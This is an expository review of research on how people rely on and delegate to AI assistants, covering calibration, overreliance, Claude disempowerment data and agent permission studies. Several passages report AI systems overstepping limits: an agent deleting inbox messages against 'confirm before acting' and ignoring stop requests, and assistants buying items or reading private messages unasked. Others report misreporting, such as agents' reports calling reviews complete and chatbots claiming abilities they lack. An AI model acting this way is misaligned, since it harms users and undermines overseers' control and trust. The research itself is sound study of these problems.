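In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed some of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, whether or not it was true.

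In one version, 128 students were never told which answers were right. On questions they had felt sure about, students who were wrong switched to the model's right answer 83% of the time, but students who were right kept their answer only 47% of the time when the model argued against it. Unlike an ordinary assistant, the model had been instructed to win the argument.

### How sure people are, and how sure the model is

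*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied the beliefs behind such choices by comparing people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence in them. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, according to UC Irvine (2025), but the models it tested, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, are now old.

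For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter of its chosen answer, relative to the other letters. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". In the first experiment, 122 people read the model's ordinary explanation of each answer, without seeing these numbers, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

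To see how well confidence matched accuracy, Steyvers and colleagues used the *expected calibration error*. It sorts answers into M groups, or bins, by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) · |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|, summed over m = 1 to M.

Here N is the total number of answers and |Bₘ| is the number in bin m. Suppose someone is 90% confident in 30 answers, of which 18 (60%) are right, and 50% confident in another 10, of which five are right. The error is 30/40 × 0.3 + 10/40 × 0, or 0.225. It would be the same if the person were underconfident by the same amount.

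The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's error and the model's. People's error was much larger for all three models. With GPT-3.5 it was about 0.29, both for people who thought they knew the topic well and for those who didn't. On the multiple-choice questions, people's error was larger mainly because they expected too many of the answers to be right.

The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers chose many questions that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right. Participants who expected the models to be as accurate as usual would have been overconfident about such hard questions.

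That objection is weaker against the *discrimination gap*, which concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a coin toss would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's scored only 0.59 to 0.60. Being too confident about everything doesn't lower this score, so people were also missing differences between the answers.

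### Long explanations and honest doubts

Length, like a conversational style, can make an answer more convincing without making it more accurate. In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations from GPT-3.5, typically 115 words, with short ones, typically 34 words, and with answers that had no explanation and gave only the model's level of confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

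People did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. They were least confident when the explanation began "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". The wording was unrelated to the model's real confidence, but when the researchers looked only at cases where the two happened to match, both gaps were smaller. This simulates an assistant that expresses its confidence accurately, though nobody in the study used one.

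On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. Wording that matched the model's confidence improved their estimates but not their answers. People who know an answer is doubtful still need to know a better one or be able to look it up.

A model's confidence is also an imperfect guide to whether its answer is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that, across various models and methods, confidence mostly scores between 0.70 and 0.85 at separating right from wrong answers to realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% would mean withholding more than half of the right answers. An assistant that expressed doubt that often would discourage users from relying on many correct answers.

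### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Participants in that study had to choose an answer, but in everyday life people can also admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how often people still do so when AI advice is available. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*.

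The researchers picked details that online text was unlikely to mention, so that the model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. Some participants worked alone, while others could ask for the model's answer or, in the last experiment, saw it automatically.

With no money at stake, people working alone declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. People with AI advice declined 1% to 6%, but they got 9.2% right, compared with 27.5% for people working alone.

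One of the experiments also measured confidence. When no money was at stake, people working alone got 28% of the questions right and gave an average confidence of 30 out of 100, which was realistic. People with AI advice got only 10% right, but their average confidence was 76, about two and a half times as high. The abstract's statement that confidence "nearly doubled" refers to the groups who could win or lose money.

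In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. When people could choose whether to ask the AI, those with money at stake asked somewhat less often. Across the three experiments, people with AI advice got 14% to 17% right when money was at stake, compared with 7% to 11% when it wasn't. People who worked alone for the same stakes still did much better, getting 27% to 33% right.

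The marking may have exaggerated the difference in right answers. One question asked what vehicle a character called Monica drives, and the researchers accepted "a car" as well as the exact answer, a blue Toyota Aygo. A vague guess could therefore be marked right, while someone who copied the model's more specific answer, a Fiat 500, would be marked wrong. The marking doesn't affect the results for "I don't know" answers or for confidence.

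### What do questions chosen for failure show?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants had no obvious way to know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would get wrong. If the assistants they normally use get most facts right, it may have been reasonable to expect the same here. The experiments show that this trust can lead people to accept wrong answers when the assistant fails, but they don't show that the trust was unreasonable.

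They also can't show how often people accept wrong answers in ordinary use, which depends on both how often the assistant is wrong and how often people accept its errors. The researchers chose the questions to fix the assistant's error rate so that they could study how often people accepted the errors. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often got the other film questions right, though all three got the question about Monica's car wrong.

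Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when advice is usually right. The effect could well be as strong, since people would have more reason to trust the advice, but it would do less harm because most of the extra answers would be correct.

The design has another limit. With almost no right advice to reject, the experiments can measure overreliance but not underreliance.

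### Signs of overreliance on screen

Researchers usually detect overreliance on a chatbot by marking people's finished work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier signs in mouse and keyboard activity. They had 77 people rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task and a GPT-4 chatbot to help.

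The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies. For the summary and the trip, they measured overreliance by counting how many of these errors ended up in each participant's work. For the ranking, they compared each person's results with and without the chatbot.

People who kept more of the errors worked differently from those who kept fewer:

- When planning the trip, they typically pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and didn't edit it. People who relied less on the chatbot pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text.
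- When ranking equipment, they went back to the chatbot for each item. The others read its answer first and then finished the ranking on their own.
- They didn't show the early period of careful reading that was typical of people who relied less on the chatbot for the summary and the trip.

Some people with high overreliance paused and questioned the chatbot's ranking before accepting it, so hesitation was not a reliable sign of caution. One of them wrote: "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me." The chatbot had instructions to defend its planted errors, so asking it for reasons was a poor way to check its answers.

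These patterns are correlations, and the one for hesitation comes from only nine people. People can also copy heavily because of a deadline, and copying would be efficient if the text were right. For the summary and the trip, the score counted only the errors that people kept, so someone who threw away everything the chatbot wrote, including the good parts, would have had a perfect score.

### How often users question an answer

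*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied what users write after a chatbot answers them. It used 489,283 exchanges from WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had made public. In 368,644 of them, the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked.

A language model sorted these replies. In 28.7% of them, the user questioned the answer, either by asking for support ("What is your source?") or by disputing it. In the rest, the user continued without visible doubt.

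This scrutiny varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These sceptical conversations made up 14.0% of conversations about technical help but only 5.2% of conversations about writing. Users may question technical answers more because mistakes are easier to notice when they make a program crash than when they weaken a paragraph.

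The answers often gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The software that detected these appeals was right in about two thirds of the cases a person reviewed. Even after allowing for its errors, appeals to authority outnumbered web addresses by roughly 16 to 1. The logs don't preserve every link users saw on screen, so the real gap may have been smaller.

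The 28.7% figure doesn't show how well people relied on the answers, because Biswas and Lin didn't assess whether the answers were right. Their measure counts a user who wrongly disputes a correct answer as scrutinising it, and one who checks a claim in a search engine and then continues the conversation as accepting it. It leaves out people who left after reading an answer. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" only gets another response from the system that wrote the answer.

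### Rejecting right answers

Researchers have long treated underreliance on automation as a failure in its own right. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished "misuse" of automation from "disuse" in 1997, and later researchers named people's tendency to reject good advice from software *algorithm aversion*. People may reject such advice because they have seen the software make mistakes, don't understand it, or overestimate their own abilities. *Knowing About Knowing* addresses the last of these reasons, warning that an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on AI appropriately.

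People also misjudge how much to rely on advice from other people. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2006 review which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, though moving halfway would make them more accurate.

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time, so overriding it made them slightly less accurate. The models got about half of all the multiple-choice questions right, which means people tended to reject answers that were worse than average, but they didn't know enough to improve on them.

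Feedback can reduce this kind of error. In another version of Jones and colleagues' experiment, students learned the right answer after each conversation. Among students whose assistant always argued for the truth, 20% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation kept their wrong answer. By the fourth conversation, only 5% did. Both figures come from a small number of students, but they suggest that people can learn to accept good advice as well as resist bad advice.

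Whether people accept an AI's judgement may also depend on the kind of judgement. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people wrongly rejected an AI's confident accusations, so sounding certain doesn't always make an AI persuasive.

Experiments like these can easily miss the most complete form of underreliance, never asking for advice, because participants usually see the advice whether they want it or not. The parents who saw Dewey's strange mistakes and chose the parenting articles instead never received advice they might have used.

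### When errors become rare

As models improve, the same habits have different consequences. Suppose a user answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions with an assistant's help, and she catches 60% of its wrong answers but also rejects 5% of its right ones.

| Invented example | Assistant right 80% of the time | Assistant right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 120 of 200 | 12 of 20 |
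| Right answers rejected | 40 of 800 | 49 of 980 |
| Questions she gets right | 880 | 943 |
| Right if she accepted everything | 800 | 980 |

Her judgement is equally good in both columns, but using it gives her more correct answers than the weaker assistant alone and fewer than the stronger one alone. With the stronger assistant, she gets 49 answers wrong by rejecting good advice and eight by accepting bad advice, so underreliance is now the more common mistake. A single wrong answer about a drug dose could still matter more than all the others. She could avoid the trade-off by looking up doubtful answers instead of overruling them, though this would take some time.

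Accepting everything would give her the best score in the second column, but Raees and Papangelis wouldn't call that appropriate reliance. They think a person who follows a highly accurate system every time is merely complying with it. Compliance makes little difference to her score while the assistant is right, but it gives her no protection when the assistant is wrong.

An assistant's good record may also make its remaining errors more convincing. In a third experiment, Jones and colleagues had an assistant argue for the wrong answer to a final question that each of 420 students had already answered correctly and felt very sure about. Among students who had discussed the earlier questions with the assistant and received feedback, it persuaded 67% if it had been right four times before, and 21% if it had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference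 that chance could explain.

People may accept a larger share of a more accurate assistant's errors but still accept fewer errors in total. For example, an assistant that is right 80% of the time gives 200 wrong answers per 1,000, and users who accept 40% of those accept 80. An assistant that is right 98% of the time gives 20 wrong answers per 1,000, and users who accept 90% of those accept 18.

Rare errors are also hard to study. If an assistant is right 98% of the time, a participant who judges 40 answers, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, will see fewer than one wrong answer on average. Researchers then need to use far more answers, or else plant errors or choose questions the assistant tends to get wrong, which makes the test less like ordinary use.

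## Handing over decisions and tasks

Someone who needs a hotel in Lisbon can ask an assistant which of five hotels is quietest, then decide for herself. She can also tell it to pick one, then book that hotel herself. Or she can tell it to book a room, and learn which hotel it chose from the confirmation email.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish *consultation*, in which people ask an AI for ideas but make the decision themselves, from *delegation*, in which they accept its output. By that definition, even accepting a chatbot's answer to a quiz question is delegation. The user takes a bigger risk when the assistant also acts on its choices, for example by buying something, because it may spend her money before she sees what it chose.

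### When delegation is excessive

People usually have good reasons to leave their tax returns to accountants and their flights to pilots. *Over-delegation* means handing over a decision or task when the assistant doesn't perform well enough to justify it, so identifying over-delegation requires knowing how well the assistant does that task.

The range of tasks worth handing to a chatbot changes quickly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. A programmer who can test the result may sensibly hand over such a task, because she loses little if it fails. In 2023, doing so would mostly have wasted her time. Even now, someone who can't tell a working program from a broken one has less reason to take that chance of failure.

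Good performance is harder to define when the right choice depends on the user. A message that a chatbot writes for someone to send to an unhappy partner may be tactful but not express what the sender feels. People may also lose something they value even when the chatbot does the work well. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites research in which young professionals said that ChatGPT undermined their sense of accomplishment when it took away the challenge.

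*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* includes a mathematical model of this problem. Suppose someone has to decide how much to give to a charity. The best amount for her is ω + θ, where ω depends on how effective the charity is and θ is how much more generous she is than the average person. An assistant that knows about the charity but not about her gives ω. If the cost of a wrong amount is the square of the error, delegating costs her θ². But if she assumes that the assistant shares a fraction ρ of her generosity, she expects it to cost only

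(1 − ρ)² θ².

With θ = 2 and ρ = 0.5, she expects a loss of 1 from delegating, when the true loss is 4. Suppose that researching the charity herself would mean a loss of 3 in time and effort, and guessing would mean a loss of 9. She delegates, although research would have been the better choice. In a related version of the model, users can end up worse off when an assistant's choices become more like people's, because they respond by delegating too much.

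People seem to assume that a chatbot will choose as a human would. In January 2025, 300 Americans made choices such as how many of 100 tokens to give a stranger, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a human user. For every problem, their average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also tended to predict choices like their own, and those with more experience of generative AI were no more accurate.

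The experiment didn't ask anyone to let GPT-4o choose for them, so the researchers didn't observe over-delegation, which is a prediction of the theoretical model. GPT-4o also had no information about the user. An assistant that has stored someone's preferences could match them better, so the same assumption would be less of a mistake.

### Decisions that people leave to Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real conversations. It analysed 1.5 million that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic.

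The researchers consider a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions go against her values. They could see what users asked for but usually not what users valued, so they measured disempowerment *potential*, or whether a conversation could have this effect. Doctors have similar potential influence over patients, and most don't misuse it.

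| Type of potential | Example of a severe case | Severe cases | Moderate or severe cases studied in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 7,200 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on it for moral judgements in general | 1 in 2,100 | 7,883 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves it many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 13,172 |

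The paper gives a rate of 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300, for severe reality distortion, and puts the rates for value judgements and actions between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The more exact figure for actions comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, and the one for value judgements comes from an unofficial summary, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*.

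The last two rows of the table concern delegation. Few people handed over decisions in every part of their lives, but action distortion was the largest group among the cases studied in detail, which include moderate ones. In a moderate case, a user might regularly ask "what should I do" about important but separate decisions.

Many of these users wanted help with a relationship. In some conversations, Claude wrote 50 to 100 or more romantic messages, with emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours", and users seemed to send them with few or no changes. Careers and money were also common subjects, while legal and medical decisions came up less often.

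Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health and wellness or society and culture. It appeared in less than 1% of conversations on software development, which made up roughly 40% of the total. The study looked for decisions that involve the user's values, so it would probably not have counted a programmer who accepted dangerous code without reading it. The low figure therefore doesn't show that programmers rarely over-delegate.

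One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But a model that rated every moderate case as severe would meet that standard, so the rates for severe cases are rough.

Sharma and colleagues also measured four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability. Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations where any of these conditions was more severe. Signs of actual disempowerment were most strongly associated with treating the chatbot as an authority and with emotional attachment to it.

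The researchers found evidence that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then written "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true rate is probably higher, because they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation.

Most people seemed to like these conversations at the time. In a separate collection of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values. It was still above average where users had come to believe something false, perhaps because they hadn't realised it.

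The ratings don't show that users prefer to hand over their decisions. Some may have received good advice, and the researchers couldn't test how the same people would have rated a reply that left the decision to them.

Disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users chose to rate. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of the increase. But different kinds of users may have started rating their conversations, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

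### Counting failures

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for overreliance in 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They counted an incident only if three language models all classified it as a case of people relying on an AI system without adequately checking or supervising it. The number of these incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all reported incidents.

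The rising count of incidents is poor evidence that people have become less careful, because incidents would also rise if more people used AI with the same care as before. The database covers every kind of AI, not just chatbots, and includes only harm that someone noticed and reported. A check is also easier to call inadequate once something has gone wrong.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. Failures in the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request for permission hadn't made clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the program contains.

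### What users think an agent is doing

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who used agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of those surveyed, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, but 62.6% had doubts about whether agents took the actions they claimed to take. One interviewee said he trusted his tool, but "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

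These answers may be compatible, because a programmer can understand the changes on her screen and still not know which files the agent read or what its subagents did. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood agents only partly or not at all, and the survey respondents had no chance to test their understanding.

Supervision also depends on whether the software enforces the user's instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the model's input, whereas a lock in the email software would have blocked the deletions regardless of what the model wrote.

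### How carefully people give permission

Many agents ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of plans for a whole task.

Approving 97% of requests would be sensible if 97% were harmless. To test whether people noticed harmful requests, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

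The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also used the result to justify a product change that has a classifier check each action and removes most requests to the user. In the test, the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if developers were three times as vigilant on their own projects as these testers, they would still miss more than half of such commands.

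In a simulation, Yan had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a day of emails, calendar changes and a trip to the airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the tasks they had given it, and seven went beyond them. One group had to approve every action. Another first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. In a third group, a model approved some actions and referred the others to the user.

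| Action nobody had requested | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Buy travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 61% |
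| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

In the third group, people approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

The people who set rules didn't get the protection they might have expected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and then usually said yes when asked. The last column overstates the difference a little because it leaves out people who had chosen "never". Including those blocked actions, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed actions one by one. Some of the people who set rules joined the study later, so the comparison between groups wasn't fully randomized.

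Some approvals were probably not mistakes. A traveller might welcome a call to confirm her flight, even if she hadn't thought of asking for one. The simulation also didn't put anyone's real money or messages at risk. But participants in all three groups said they had a lot of control, so people's sense of control is a poor guide to how much an assistant does beyond its task.

### Checking the finished work

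Users can supervise an agent without approving each step. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, new users of Claude Code let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching for problems, although the figures don't show how many problems they missed.

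In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% of practitioners said they reviewed an agent's changes themselves, and 39.1% said they used another tool or agent to check them. But 40.2% sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring, and 42.1% sometimes skipped or cut short reading its reasoning for lack of time, tiredness or too much information. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and they may have overstated how careful they are.

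An agent's final report sometimes describes a review as complete when it isn't, so a user who reads only the report may miss the gaps. Running the program or opening the changed files gives her evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account.

People can also supervise too much. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but one would also expect sensible users to intervene less as their agent improved.

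### Do mistaken beliefs lead people to delegate?

People seem to hand over more to an assistant when they overestimate it, and the evidence for this is fairly good when the belief is about accuracy. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work through grammar, travel planning and questions about images, deciding each time whether to accept an AI's output or act on their own. The more accurate people believed the AI to be, the more often they accepted its output.

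People also carried those beliefs over to new tasks, even though the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. Someone who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI started the next with 3 to 4 points more. People then corrected their beliefs at about half the ideal rate. If the evidence justified a drop in confidence from 80% to 60%, for example, they would typically drop only to about 70%. Users could therefore trust a chatbot too much with an itinerary because it is good at grammar, or too little because it is bad at grammar.

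Believing that an assistant is accurate is different from believing that it remembers, acts or intends. Chen and colleagues used a video to make people think of language models as having more of a mind, but the viewers didn't follow an assistant's answers more often. Akbulut and colleagues found that people didn't accept more of a chatbot's impossible ideas when it remembered them from earlier conversations. Both experiments tested whether people took advice, so they don't show whether such beliefs affect which tasks people hand over.

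The Claude conversations seem to show the opposite, since people who treated the chatbot as an authority or felt attached to it also handed over more. But the categories overlap. A user who wrote "tell me what to do" could count both as treating Claude as an authority and as leaving it a decision, and the same model rated both from the same text. A crisis may also lead someone both to become attached to a chatbot and to stop making decisions.

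Some individual cases link people's reliance on a chatbot to a false belief about what it does. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief in 2023 with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. One of the lawyers told the judge that he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine and hadn't thought it could invent a case. If he had known that it was producing text without looking anything up, he would have had a strong reason to check. The link is hard to doubt in such cases, but we can't tell from them how much of people's delegation depends on false beliefs.

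Much of this delegation seems to have simpler causes than overestimating the agent. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Another, with three hours to deliver some code, said "I'm not going to read anything" and planned only to test the result. In the survey, 31.8% of respondents paid less attention once an agent had proved reliable. People can do all of this while judging the agent correctly, and the many practitioners who doubted their agents' claims evidently kept using the agents.

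These explanations also rely on people knowing their own motives. The testers who approved dangerous commands may have been tired after 50 requests, but those requests had also been harmless, so some testers may have come to believe that requests were always safe. Either fatigue or that mistaken belief would have led them to approve the commands.

An experiment could test whether people rely on a chatbot's promised reminder mainly because they believe it can send one or because relying on it is convenient. Researchers could give everyone the same assistant, which has no scheduler, and have it promise a reminder. They could tell a random half of the users beforehand that it can't act once the chat ends, and put half of each group under time pressure. If mistaken beliefs matter most, the users who were told about the limit should set many more alarms of their own than those who weren't. If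 convenience matters most, telling them should make little difference, and the people in a hurry should set the fewest alarms.

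## What corrects mistaken beliefs

One way to correct a mistaken belief about a chatbot is to tell people the facts in advance, for example that it can't act once the chat ends. Developers can also change the chatbot's replies or what appears around them on the screen, and some laws require a notice that the user is talking to AI. Ibrahim and colleagues sort remedies for overreliance similarly, by whether they change the model, the system around it or the user.

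A remedy for one mistaken belief may do nothing for another. A link to a source may help someone who would otherwise accept a wrong answer, but it won't help someone waiting for a reminder that the chatbot never set. The most direct remedy for false promises is to stop the model from making them. Tang and colleagues' three fixes did this with varying success, but they also led models to decline some requests for reminders they could have set.

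### Replies that express doubt

Wrong answers are harder to prevent, so researchers have tried having the chatbot warn people about them. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, tested such warnings in September 2023, in the medical-question experiment described earlier. Participants answered eight yes-or-no questions and could use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw the AI's answers, half of which were right. For two of those groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt.

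| Group | Correct on all questions | Correct where the AI was right | Correct where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without doubts | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but" | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |

Doubts phrased in the first person reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 67% to 52%, with no loss on the questions the AI got right. This is surprising because the researchers added the doubts at random, so a doubt gave no clue to whether an answer was wrong. The doubts may have made people more careful in general. People in the first-person group rejected 43.6% of the wrong answers that came without a doubt, compared with 33.0% in the group that saw no doubts.

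Doubts expressed in the first person also made people less willing to use the system. Their average willingness rating fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, and one participant complained that the AI was "very non-committal". Impersonal doubts didn't reduce willingness, but they also helped less. Steyvers and colleagues' simulation suggested that doubts matching the model's real confidence should work better than random ones.

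How confident the wording sounds also affects how often people rely on an answer. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, but the differences between these three are large.

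### Explanations and sources

A chatbot can also give people something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 Americans an AI's answers to eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to real and mostly accurate web pages, and some with both.

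| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, while sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. When people saw an answer with neither, they agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

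The best display depends on how accurate the assistant is. With this assistant, people got about 53% of the questions right when shown sources alone and 52% when shown both sources and explanations. If they responded the same way to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would get 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both. On these figures, adding explanations to sources would improve people's accuracy once the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time.

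Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. People who opened a source still agreed with the AI's wrong answers 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people who had links but didn't open them. Some of that gap may come from differences between people who click links and people who don't.

People also agreed with fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7%, compared with 83.3% when the explanations were consistent). Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, but Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions.

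Sources can also create a mistaken belief. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and one took a citation to mean that the information came from that source. That belief would have been wrong in the experiment, because the researchers got the answers from ChatGPT and the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

### Questions before the answer

An assistant that asks what the user wants can give a more suitable answer, but the user may then assume it has taken care of everything else too. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 180 people.

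Each participant used an assistant to make three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, and each decision came with a list of requirements. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. One of the three recommendations met every requirement, and the other two each failed to meet one. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that a participant could install herself, as she preferred, but that would take two weeks to arrive when she needed it within one.

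| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions had the effects designers want. People felt better understood, were more satisfied, and asked for changes to suit their taste in 11% of cases instead of 19%. They also saw less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant was about the same.

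Most of the extra mistakes participants accepted concerned topics the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in one of those topics and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. They may have considered a topic settled once they had discussed it, or been pleased to see their own choice in the answer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Participants accepted faulty recommendations even though 143 of the 180 said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI.

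### Showing abilities outside the conversation

Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot can set reminders might ask it. O'Brien and colleagues found WildChat users who asked whether the chatbot could run code or make pictures. Its answers were unreliable, and it sometimes claimed abilities it didn't have. A model's training data can't show how a company will later set up a particular product. The model may have a list of its tools in the context window, but the user can't see whether it does. Some users kept insisting even after a truthful "no", which O'Brien and colleagues say may be rational when people know that a chatbot makes things up.

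They therefore propose showing the assistant's abilities outside the chat, with icons or a standard "specs sheet". The sheet should also list common features the assistant lacks, because people tend to overestimate automated assistants. A user might see "Web search: on" and "Reminders: not on this plan" beside the text box. To be reliable, these lines would have to come from the product's settings and change with the user's plan and mode.

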